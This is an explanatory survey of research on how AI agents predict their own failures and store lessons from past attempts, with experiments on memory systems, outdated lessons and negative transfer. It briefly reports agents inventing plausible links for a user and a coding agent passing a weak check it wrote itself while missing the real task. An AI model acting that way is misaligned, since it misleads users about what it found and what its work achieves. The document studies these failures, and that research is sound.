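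Hathidara separated two abilities that an ordinary AUROC combines: recognising which tasks the agent will fail, and recognising which attempts at the same task will fail. Suppose an agent tries two database migrations four times each on test copies, and succeeds three times on the first and once on the second. It could learn to forecast, before starting, a 75% chance of success for the first and 25% for the second. But all four attempts at a migration begin the same way, so at that point the agent has no basis for predicting which of them will fail.

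This limits how well any forecast made before starting can do. The example has four successes and four failures, which make 16 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in nine pairs, the failure in one, and the two tie in six. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (9 + 3) / 16 = 0.75, even with perfectly accurate probabilities. An AUROC of 0.7 on real tasks may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it seems. Barkan and colleagues used only contracts that every model had solved or every model had failed, so forecasters could have scored much higher on them.

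On household tasks in a text-based game, training improved the agent's ability to recognise tasks, but did not detectably improve its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Before training, the agent's confidence at the first step was nearly useless. When Hathidara removed the randomness from its answers, it stated exactly 50% on each of 64 tasks. Training raised AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the version of the reward. At that step, the agent had chosen its first action but had not seen the result.

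Hathidara's explanation is that all six attempts at a hard task often fail. Training then lowers the agent's confidence in that task from the first step onwards, but the agent has no successful attempts to compare with the failed ones, so it can't learn to tell them apart. In TextWorld, another text-based game, the trained agent got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones over the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full length of an attempt.

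Before committing, an agent needs to know which tasks it will fail. Training improved how well agents ranked tasks by their chance of failure more clearly than showing models their past results did, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks were very different. Training also didn't help the agent choose tasks when Hathidara let it look around for a few steps first. When the agent attempted only the half of the household tasks in which it was most confident over its first three steps, it completed about 36% of them before training and 35% to 36% afterwards. The untrained agent could already rank whole tasks well once it had seen the results of its first actions. Training mainly let it rank them earlier, which is most useful when even the first few steps use a lot of resources or are hard to undo.

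## How do agents store past failures, and do stored failures help them finish more tasks?

Hathidara's training stored past outcomes in the model's weights, where nobody can read or correct them. A memory-augmented agent instead keeps written records outside the model. In most experiments it finishes more tasks than the same agent without a memory. Lessons from failures seem to contribute to the gain, though probably less than lessons from successes do. They help little if the diagnosis of the failure is wrong or the lesson never reaches the model.

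### From CHEF to ExpeL

Looking up past failures before planning is much older than language models. In 1986 Kristian Hammond described CHEF, a program that created Szechwan recipes by adapting ones it had stored. To make stir-fried beef with broccoli, it took a recipe for beef with green beans and swapped the vegetable. It ran the new recipe through a simulator, a set of rules about what happens to ingredients as they cook. The simulated broccoli came out soggy because the beef had released liquid into the pan. CHEF traced the cause through the rules and changed the recipe to cook the two separately. It stored the repaired recipe with a warning that stir-frying meat with a crisp vegetable makes the vegetable soggy.

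When CHEF later had to make chicken with snow peas, it checked its warnings before choosing a recipe. The new dish also combined meat with a crisp vegetable, so before simulating any cooking, CHEF looked for a recipe that already avoided the problem and adapted the repaired beef and broccoli recipe.

CHEF could do this because Hammond had written its cooking rules by hand. The rules determined whether a dish had failed, why, and which features of a new request would cause the same trouble. An agent that works on websites or software rarely has such rules, so it usually has to rely on a language model to judge all three.

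Reflexion (2023) used a language model to write the explanation, but mainly to help the agent retry the same task. ExpeL (2023) carried lessons over to new tasks. It collected successful and failed attempts at a set of training tasks, compared them and wrote general insights. For each new task, it added these insights to the model's input, along with examples of similar tasks the agent had completed.

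### How a failure becomes a lesson

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that repeats this cycle after every task. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system from IBM, and one of its examples illustrates the steps. An agent fills a cart in an online shop and tries to check out, but the order fails because the account has no payment method.

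The first step in storing a failure is to judge the outcome. ReasoningBank has a language model read the request and the trajectory and label the attempt a success or a failure, without access to the correct answer. For example, if an agent gives up after a shop rejects its order, the label should be "failure".

Next, the system needs to explain why the agent failed. Fang and colleagues point out that an agent may fail at step 15 because of a decision it made at step 3, so their system has a language model separate the immediate cause of a failure from its root cause. In the shop, the immediate cause is the missing payment method, and the root cause is that the agent assumed the account was ready without checking.

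The model then writes the lesson. ReasoningBank asks for strategies when an attempt succeeded and for pitfalls when it failed, and it stores each lesson in three parts. For the failed checkout, they might read as follows:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Check payment details before checkout |
| Description | An order fails if the account has no payment method. |
| Content | Before placing an order, look up the account's saved payment methods. If there are none, ask the user for one before continuing. |

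The lesson leaves out the shop's name and the items in the cart so it can apply to other orders, but it still includes a specific check. Fang and colleagues argue that vague advice, such as telling an agent to make sure payment works, is of little use.

Suppose the next task is to order printer paper from another shop. To find relevant lessons, the system converts the text of each task into a vector, a list of numbers, using a model trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. A common way to compare two vectors u and v is their cosine similarity,

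similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the new order is (0.8, 0.6), an old order at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96, while an old task about cancelling a newsletter at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0. ReasoningBank takes the lessons attached to the past tasks that score highest.

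This search finds tasks with similar descriptions, whereas CHEF looked for the features that had caused a failure. An order for concert tickets could fail because the same payment method is missing, yet have a very different description from the first order. IBM's system can instead have a language model choose the lessons, which allows more reasoning about the task but requires another model call.

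Finally, the system inserts the lessons into the agent's instructions before its first action. This makes ReasoningBank a closer test of consulting a record before committing than retry experiments. When the new task ends, ReasoningBank adds the resulting lessons to its store without merging or deleting any, whereas IBM's system merges overlapping lessons.

Errors can enter at every step, starting with the outcome label. On shopping websites, ReasoningBank's judge labelled attempts correctly 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different accuracy and found that the agent completed about as many tasks with 70% accuracy as with 90%, though perfect labels gave the best result. A mislabelled attempt can still produce a sensible lesson, since checking for a payment method is good advice whether or not the order went through.

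Wrong labels do more harm when an agent uses the record to estimate a base rate. If 80% of attempts succeed and the judge correctly labels 72.7% of both successes and failures, it will count 0.8 × 0.727 + 0.2 × 0.273, or 64%, as successes. An agent could complete more tasks with such a record and still get a poor forecast from the record's counts.

### Do failures add anything to successes?

Experiments on stored lessons mostly measure how many tasks an agent completes, how many steps it takes or how much it spends, rather than how well it predicts success or risks.

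By those measures, the evidence for memory as a whole is fairly good. Ouyang and colleagues tested ReasoningBank on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of shopping, discussion and software-development websites. ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% and of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0% to 57.4%.

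To isolate the value of failures, they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks with three memory systems, first storing only successful attempts and then storing failed ones as well. Synapse stores whole trajectories, and Agent Workflow Memory stores reusable routines. Their designers built both for successful attempts. Without any memory, the agent completed 73 tasks. The percentages that Ouyang and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

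| System | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 76 (40.6%) | 78 (41.7%) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 83 (44.4%) | 79 (42.2%) |
| ReasoningBank | 87 (46.5%) | 93 (49.7%) |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that ReasoningBank can make use of failures, while the older systems can't. A plausible reason is that a routine drawn from a failed attempt may repeat the mistake, whereas ReasoningBank records what to avoid. In the shop example, a stored routine of filling the cart and checking out would lead the next agent to the same rejected order.

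But the differences are small. With failures added, ReasoningBank completed six more tasks and Agent Workflow Memory completed four fewer. A 95% interval for ReasoningBank's gain runs from about −7 to +13 percentage points, ignoring that both versions attempted the same tasks. ReasoningBank completed 20 more tasks with memory than without it, and storing only successful attempts accounted for 14 of the 20.

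An agent may learn more from its failures by comparing several attempts at the same task. When an agent tried each shopping task five times and compared the attempts before writing its lessons, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. PreFlect's list of planning errors also came from such comparisons. The method requires the agent to repeat each task, which isn't possible for something like a live database migration.

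ReasoningBank also shortened successful attempts more than failed ones. On GitLab, a site where developers manage code, successful attempts fell from an average of 8.6 steps to 7.6, while failed ones fell only from 15.7 to 15.5. Even if the lessons taught the agent to recognise tasks it would fail, it didn't use that knowledge to stop early.

### What failures and successes each contribute

A larger experiment separated the two kinds of lesson. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) presents DualPM, a system that reviews an agent's work after every 20 tasks and keeps up to ten lessons about what worked and ten about what went wrong. The agent sees all of these lessons before each task, so it doesn't have to retrieve the relevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked through four series of 200 tasks, each of which required finding several tools among hundreds and using them correctly. The first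 20 tasks in each series were used to produce the first lessons, and the remaining 720 were used for the comparison.

| Lessons shown | Required tools found | Correct share of relevant tool calls | Average turns | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| Failures only | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| Successes only | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

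Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes helped it make fewer wrong calls and finish sooner. In one task, a user preparing a class presentation wanted a fact about the number 42, links to learning resources on diversity and inclusion, and an example sentence for the word "excellent". Without memory, the agent ran a single broad search that found only a dictionary. It answered the rest from its own knowledge and invented plausible links. With both kinds of lessons, it searched for each item separately and found a tool for all three.

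Reading failure lessons like these before committing could help an agent that overlooks a whole part of a task. It may help less if the agent knows what to do but does it badly.

All three versions of the memory produced significantly more correct answers than no memory, but the differences among them were not statistically significant. Adding failures to successes raised the share of correct answers by one percentage point, or about seven answers in 720. The combined list had room for twice as many lessons, so the gain may come from having more lessons rather than from including failures.

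DualPM also defines failure more broadly than most systems, counting a single bad tool call even in an attempt that succeeded. This gives the agent far more mistakes to learn from, so a company whose migrations nearly all succeed could still collect useful warnings. The results therefore don't show how much an agent can learn from attempts that failed outright.

Fang and colleagues likewise look for lessons in every kind of attempt. Their system writes one type of tip from clean successes, another from failures the agent recovered from, and a third from successes that took more steps than necessary, such as removing items from a cart one by one when a single command would empty it. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, the tips raised the share of completed scenarios by up to 14.3 percentage points on tasks the system had not learned from. On complex tasks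 the gain was 28.5 points, a relative increase of 149%, which implies a rise from about 19% to 48%. These gains come from the whole system, so they can't be credited to the lessons about failures.

### An instruction to record only failures

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent must decide what to remember before it knows what it will face next. In one experiment, Claude models answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, the model learned the correct answer and could write a note. Each question began a new session, so the model could carry forward only its notes.

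Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 clearly benefited from a memory folder when they were simply told that they had one. Anthropic then tried adding specific rules, one at a time. Both models lost most of the benefit when the rule was to record only failures, according to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

A likely reason is that a saved correct answer to a database question can confirm which table holds the information and how to query it, while a note about a failed query may only rule out one approach. In the DualPM experiment, failure lessons alone kept 2.9 of the 5.1 percentage points gained in correct answers. Those lessons had to include constructive guidance, and they could draw on successful attempts that contained a mistake. Together, the two results suggest that an agent should store its failures alongside whatever eventually worked.

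Newer Claude models generally wrote better notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses about why its answers had been wrong. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Most of Opus 5's entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls.

The benefit did not keep growing with every new model, however. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's work, reports that Opus 5's average score rose from 0.564 without memory to about 0.82 with it. The newer Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.644 to 0.833 and Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838. Both gained less because they scored higher without memory and ended at about the same level as Opus 5. A stronger model may have less to learn from its record on a task like this one.

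Detailed instructions helped when a model was not using its memory properly. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in fewer than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read the notes first and test its guesses, the model's score nearly doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports a rise from 0.364 to 0.641, which is probably the same result.

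### Hundreds of notes, or about ten

In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude models a folder for notes and had them play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game. After roughly 10,000 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's main marker of progress. Claude Fable 5 had nine files plus a summary page and had won four badges.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a file for every battle, item and character it met. The game changed constantly, so the files went out of date, and the model spent more and more time maintaining them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 saved plans, routes and rules it had worked out, and skipped facts already on the screen, such as its location and money.

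The two models were more than a year apart, and Fable 5 would probably have gone further whatever notes it kept. The comparison therefore can't show that keeping fewer notes causes better play, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly lost time filing notes.

After seven throws failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and caught one immediately. It then wrote a rule to change the timing whenever more than three throws fail. 机器之心 presents this as a useful note, but catching creatures depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the new timing helped. An agent that writes a rule after a single recovery can easily record a coincidence. For example, if a database connection recovered by itself after a migration just as the agent changed an unrelated setting, the agent could record that change as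 the fix.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models explain failures. The researchers collected 1,821 attempts at six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores, web shopping and travel planning. AI annotators marked where each attempt went wrong and why, and human experts settled disagreements about the main failures.

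They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B three questions about each attempt: whether it contained a failure worth addressing, at which steps the failure occurred, and what kind of failure it was. Both models answered the first question correctly about 94% of the time, but most attempts contained at least one serious failure, so a model could do well by always answering yes. Even when told which steps to look at, GPT-4.1 named the right kind of failure only 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%. The models answered all three questions correctly for fewer than 30% of attempts.

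Huang and colleagues tested whether reflection changes an agent's behaviour. They showed the agent one attempt that contained a particular kind of mistake, sometimes followed by unrelated attempts. They then placed it in a task just before the point where another agent had made the same kind of mistake, such as repeatedly walking back and forth between the yard and the office in a text adventure. They measured how often the agent avoided the mistake.

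Agents that stored lessons generally avoided more mistakes than agents that did not. But only fully correct reflections were strongly associated with avoiding the mistake, and agents tended to lose early lessons as unrelated attempts accumulated. They also drew lessons that were too specific to one situation, which hurt their performance on other tasks.

The association doesn't prove that correct explanations helped, since an obvious mistake is easier both to explain and to avoid. But a partly correct explanation can easily produce useless advice. If an agent blames the failed checkout on a slow website, its lesson will be to wait longer, and the next order will fail in the same way. An agent can still draw a good lesson from an attempt with the wrong label, but usually not from the wrong cause, which may explain why ReasoningBank could tolerate many wrong labels while Huang and colleagues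 found so little benefit from incomplete reflections.

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may diagnose failures better. The test also begins in the middle of a task, so it measures whether an agent avoids an imminent mistake, which is easier than predicting the mistake from a plan.

A false note in *Pokémon Red* caused a similar but longer-lasting problem. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with an entrance in the west and an exit in the east. It used a Pokémon Center near the entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side. After leaving the building, Claude recorded that it had finished with Mt. Moon. It then fell down a one-way ledge that led back to an earlier road, and concluded that it had walked too far west.

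Claude went back to the earlier road three times, eventually retreated to the previous city, and never reached Cerulean City, beyond the mountain. With the false note in memory, Claude came up with another wrong explanation after each new failure.

Anthropic then ran an offline review on the same folder, a process it calls dreaming. Claude compared its notes with the logs of its earlier sessions, found the error and rewrote the note. Starting from the corrected folder, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often a review catches such errors or introduces new ones. But Claude could correct the note only because the logs still existed. If a developer keeps the lessons but deletes the logs, neither the agent nor a person can check a doubtful lesson.

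### Lessons that never reach the model

Even a correct lesson is useless if the agent doesn't see it. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The agent received 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, and each rule came up eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. The agent always saw a label that identified the rule. It could ask for worked examples or submit an answer. Each example and each wrong answer used one unit of the puzzle's 16-unit budget, and failing the puzzle used all 16. The researchers compared each agent with a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle.

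GLM-5.3 Flash, running in an agent program called prime-agent, wrote a rule in words for every type of puzzle. But prime-agent showed the model only six stored entries at the start of a session and chose them before the puzzle appeared. The model received the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle type returned (26%), close to the 24% expected from choosing six of 25 rules at random.

Over three runs, memory nevertheless reduced GLM's spending by 25% on new puzzles of types it had already seen. A much simpler program reduced spending by 44% just by saving the worked examples the model had already paid for and showing them again. GLM solved nearly every puzzle in the series, so its memory could hardly increase the number it completed and mostly reduced what it spent to solve them.

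OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had different problems with its notes in three agent programs. In prime-agent, a note survived a session only if the model marked it as global. The model never did this, although its instructions explained the rule. Hermes-agent loaded its notes every time, but they contained only general advice. Openclaw never moved a note into its long-term memory. Telling the model to save anything that might help made a measurable difference only in prime-agent.

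A precise procedure worked much better. Lenton and colleagues told the model to write each rule as short code, test it on the worked examples, save it for that type of puzzle and run it when the type came back. With this procedure, GPT-6 Luna's memory cut spending on familiar types by 62% to 72% across the three programs, and GLM's cut it by 74%. However, an outside expert had to supply the procedure, and it suits puzzles whose rules can be expressed exactly in code.

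One way to prevent the six-entry problem is to always show the agent a short index of its memory. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file that lists where the details are stored. Lorica advises developers to keep testing retrieval as the memory grows. They could take past tasks with a known relevant lesson and count how often the system retrieves it. This would be simple in Continual-ARC because each puzzle is labeled. A new database migration has no label that identifies which earlier failure it resembles, so its developers would first have to decide which lessons the system should retrieve.

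On 100 puzzles with rules the agents had never seen, no method based on stored notes measurably reduced spending. But when Lenton and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate GLM's moves, its spending on these puzzles fell by 29%. It solved 47 to 52 of them in repeated tests, up from 13 to 26 before training, though part of the improvement came from learning to operate prime-agent.

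ReasoningBank's stored lessons, by contrast, did help with new tasks. One likely reason is that the new tasks in WebArena used the same few websites as the old ones, so a lesson about finding an order history could apply again. The unseen puzzles shared only abstract operations with the earlier ones, such as moving or recolouring shapes. A company's next migration probably falls in between, with the same servers and disk limits as before but different tables and data.

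## When does memory make an agent fail at tasks it could have done?

Stored notes merely failed to help on the unseen puzzles, but retrieved memory can also make an agent fail at a task it could have done without that memory. This is called negative transfer. An average score can hide it, because an agent that gains ten tasks and loses five has the same total as one that gains five and loses none.

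Negative transfer, in which memory makes an agent fail at a task it could have done, is hard to measure because agents also fail by chance. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a task will complete it three times in a row 73% of the time, and its next attempt will still fail one time in ten, even if memory has no effect. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured these chance failures on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. They took the tasks that an agent without memory had solved in at least two of three attempts and ran it on them again, still without memory. It failed 9.7% of the time. Someone who simply compared results before and after adding memory would therefore blame memory for many failures that would have happened anyway.

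Lee and colleagues examined 355 failures by agents with memory, all on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without it. They used a language model to compare each failure with a successful attempt, find where the two diverged and look for a cause. They traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the item was wrong. In 41 the agent used a valid item where it did not apply, in 45 it misused one, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory.

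### Lessons that have gone out of date

A lesson can be correct when an agent writes it and become wrong when a tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar expected invitees' names under "attendees", and the other under "guests". An agent completed a task on one version, then did a similar task either on the same version, where its experience was still valid, or on the other one. For comparison, some agents did only the final task. Nothing warned the agents of a change. The calendar that expected "guests" accepted a request with "attendees" but stored an event with no participants.

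| What the documentation explains | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed values, but not their meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Everything the agent needs | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

These success rates combine six models. In the top row, the documentation might give priority as a number from 1 to 4 without explaining whether 1 or 4 is highest. Experience helps a lot there while it is valid, but once the meaning has changed, agents do worse with it than with no experience at all.

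The agents failed because they stopped checking. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it before their first change in every run, while agents with experience, valid or not, did so in at most 6% of runs. Even when the tool's own definition listed the new field or value, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time. One model noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The success rate of agents with outdated experience fell with more practice, from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

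The harm occurs with several ways of storing experience. Xu and colleagues also gave agents tasks that they could hardly do without remembering an earlier one, such as inviting "my review panel". They kept the experience in the conversation, in a memory file, as retrieved notes or as a reusable script with notes. Outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when it was kept in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points in the other three cases. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often, which may explain why their success fell less.

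All of these agents had succeeded at the earlier task, so the experiment tests records of success. A warning about a failure can also go out of date. If the company buys a much larger disk, freeing up space before a migration becomes unnecessary, but doing it wastes only a little time. A recorded fix is more dangerous. The note "the lock timed out, so raise this setting" records something that worked, and an agent that stores it will probably use the setting's old name after an update, as the agents did with the calendar.

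Xu and colleagues tried several remedies. Announcing that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction in the agent's general instructions to check the documentation lowered it to 29%, because agents followed it in the earlier task but not in the final one. Instructions placed next to the request worked much better:

| Instruction next to the request | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
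|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Checking the result is the only one of these that helps when the documentation lacks the answer, but it more than doubles the number of model calls. It also happens after the action, which is acceptable for a calendar entry that the agent can edit. A company moving its customer database would need to run the check on a copy before switching its website over.

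A few outdated details in an otherwise good record can make an agent fail at tasks it could do without the record. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents logs of relevant, successful attempts at household tasks in a text-based game. Some commands in the logs used an old format. With Qwen2.5-14B, a small model, success fell from 72.4% without memory to 20.1% with the logs. Correcting the old commands, which were on 19 of 877 lines, raised it to 82.1%. Cutting the logs to about an eighth of their length without correcting them gave only 23.1%, so length was not the main problem. A larger version of the model lost less, falling from 87.3% to 69.4%. The researchers could correct the logs easily because they already knew the new form of each old command, but a developer may not know it.

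Different kinds of record also remain useful under different changes. In *MemTransfer*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave a navigation agent records of expert routes in a simulated warehouse. With detailed records, the agent reached its goal at least 95% of the time from the original starting point, but its success rate fell by 48 to 49 percentage points from a new one. With a written summary of the warehouse, its success rate was almost the same from both starting points. But when an aisle was blocked, agents with the summary kept only 39% of their earlier success rate, compared with 56% to 58% for those with detailed records.

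### Retiring lessons and leaving values open

A memory system can retire lessons that no longer hold. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give a condition for when failing to do so makes memory worse than none:

ξη > b,

where ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated lesson, η is the probability that it follows the lesson, and b is how much the still-valid lessons raise its success rate. If an outdated lesson turns up in 40% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the lesson costs 20 percentage points, and the valid lessons need to add more than that. The calendar experiments suggest that η can be high. When the documentation was incomplete, every agent with outdated experience began by using the old meaning.

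Zhou and colleagues simulated such a change with simple programs in place of a language model. After the correct tool for a job had switched, a memory that only ever added entries succeeded in 21% of tasks, no memory in 31%, and their system, TEPA, in 95%. For each lesson, TEPA counts the observations that support it (s) and contradict it (f), and estimates its reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

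TEPA retires a lesson when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under that rule alone, a lesson with six confirmations would remain active after fifteen contradictions. TEPA therefore also retires a lesson when its recent success rate is below 34%, judged on as few as three results, so two contradictions in three results can be enough. Retired lessons go into an archive, where people can inspect them and the system can restore them.

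TEPA's counting works best for tasks that an agent repeats often. A company that moves its database once a year might have two bad migrations before the system retired the lesson behind them. The system also has to recognise that two observations concern the same question, which is easy for a user's stated preference and harder for a general lesson about planning. When Zhou and colleagues used a real language model to answer questions about facts that had changed, TEPA scored 89%, compared with 58% for a memory that kept everything. But replacing each old fact with the newest one also scored 89%, so counting helps mainly when nobody tells the agent what has changed.

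Another remedy is to record which details may vary. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) follows agents through puzzle games that come without instructions. In one game, a control reversed direction at level 5 and again at level 6. Claude Opus 5 still used the old direction at level 5 in all three of its runs. In two runs it then rewrote its script to require the direction as an input each time, and at level 6 it found the right one within a few actions. In the third run it only corrected the value, and it made the same mistake again at level 6. These runs cleared 179 to 183 of the 183 levels across all games, so the mistake mostly added moves.

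A migration lesson can likewise leave specific values to be checked each time. "Measure the free disk space and compare it with the size of the tables" will stay useful longer than "The disk has 200 gigabytes free."

### Old solutions to different problems

Even an up-to-date lesson can do harm if the new task only looks like the old one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on real software projects in *MemDev-Bench*. A coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked through earlier tasks from a project while one of five memory systems kept a record, and then attempted a new task from the same project. The researchers picked out 76 tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts without memory, and read its failed attempts at them with memory. In 115 of those failures, stored material had visibly shaped the faulty decision. The researchers sorted these into four patterns, which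 can overlap. The migration examples below are invented.

| Pattern | What the agent does | Example in a migration |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility mismatch | Relies on assumptions that do not fit the task | Uses a batch command that the new database program lacks |
| Misapplied transfer | Applies an old fix to the wrong part or stage | Changes the text encoding during import, when the export garbles the names |
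| Scope expansion | Extends an old solution beyond what the task needs | Reorganises every table because one earlier migration required it |
| Failure to revise | Keeps following the old solution despite contrary evidence | Keeps making batches smaller although the error is a full disk |

Misapplied transfer was the most common pattern, and it often occurred after the agent had found the right file. Compatibility mismatches were most frequent when the record contained only related tasks, so an old solution is not necessarily safe to reuse just because it came from a similar task.

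Memory visibly caused failure in about 3% of the 3,420 runs (five systems, three kinds of project history and three attempts at each of 76 tasks). When the record mixed related and unrelated tasks, memory raised average success from 35.3% to 38.8% on tasks the agent usually failed without it, and lowered it from 94.0% to 93.5% on tasks the agent usually solved. On these figures, memory does more harm than good if the agent would usually solve more than seven in eight of its tasks without it. The differences are small enough to be partly chance, so this threshold is rough.

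Memory helped less when the record included unrelated tasks. When the record held only related tasks, average success was 39.9% on the harder group and 94.9% on the easier one. Across both groups, weighted by number of tasks, memory raised success by about 2.3 percentage points with a related record and 1.0 with a mixed one.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, gave coding agents memories from kinds of programming entirely different from their current task. Short general lessons raised GPT-5-mini's average score on six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%, while raw logs raised it only to 53.4%. But memory also made the agent fail some tasks. Sometimes a superficially similar case led it to make wrong assumptions, as when it applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ task. Lessons about testing could also give it false confidence, so that it passed an easy check it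 had written itself and missed what the task required.

Asking a language model to screen the memories did not solve the problem here. On three of the benchmarks, the average score was 58.4% without memory and 63.0% when the system retrieved the memories closest in meaning. It was 59.8% when a model chose the most helpful memories from a longer list, and 60.8% when a model rewrote them to fit the task. These differences amount to only a few tasks on each benchmark. Kim and colleagues suspect that a model can't easily foresee at the start of a long task what knowledge it will need, which would be a problem for any agent that consults its record only once, before it commits.

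Tasks with opposite goals are especially easy to confuse because their wording can be similar, as in "heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies". *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. For a group of tasks about finding living things, the agent program Hermes retrieved a stored procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. An agent without memory solved the task.

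The memory system STRATA labels each procedure with its operation and its object, and uses these labels when it searches. Labels alone don't always prevent it from retrieving the wrong procedure. If the task is to cool tin, a procedure for heating tin shares the object and a procedure for cooling lead shares the operation. Both match the labels equally well, so STRATA retrieves the heating procedure if its wording is closer to the task's. STRATA therefore also links procedures with opposite operations, so that retrieving one brings up the other with a warning not to confuse them. In its developers' tests, these links raised its score on ScienceWorld from 78.7 to 96.7 and on household tasks from 89.5 to 98.6. The household result is more reliable because it comes from 134 tasks, while the ScienceWorld test has only 23. On website tasks, where opposite operations are less common, the links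 added only 1.8 points.

The researchers wrote the list of opposites by hand, and it contains two pairs, heat/cool and create/delete. Neither is obviously related to finding living things, so the rule might miss the case that best illustrates the danger. Developers could write such a list for a narrow field like database work, where importing and exporting are an obvious pair.

### Does showing an agent a failure invite it to repeat it?

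Agents tend to copy the examples they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave three agents examples of past tasks along with the outputs they had produced. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. The new output could then enter the memory and spread the mistake further. Starting from the same initial examples, the researchers compared four rules for adding to the memory:

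| What the agent adds to its memory | Health-record queries | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Adding every attempt to memory made two of the agents clearly worse, but those agents received the faulty outputs as examples to follow, without labels marking them as failures. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which models made more errors after seeing their own errors, which also suggests that showing a model its mistakes can be harmful.

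Agents can copy good habits too. Xu and colleagues replaced an agent's earlier task with a history they had written themselves. Among agents with outdated experience, 84% checked their own result when the history ended with a check, compared with 17% when it had no such step. A log that includes a mistake, its discovery and its correction might therefore teach an agent to look for that mistake.

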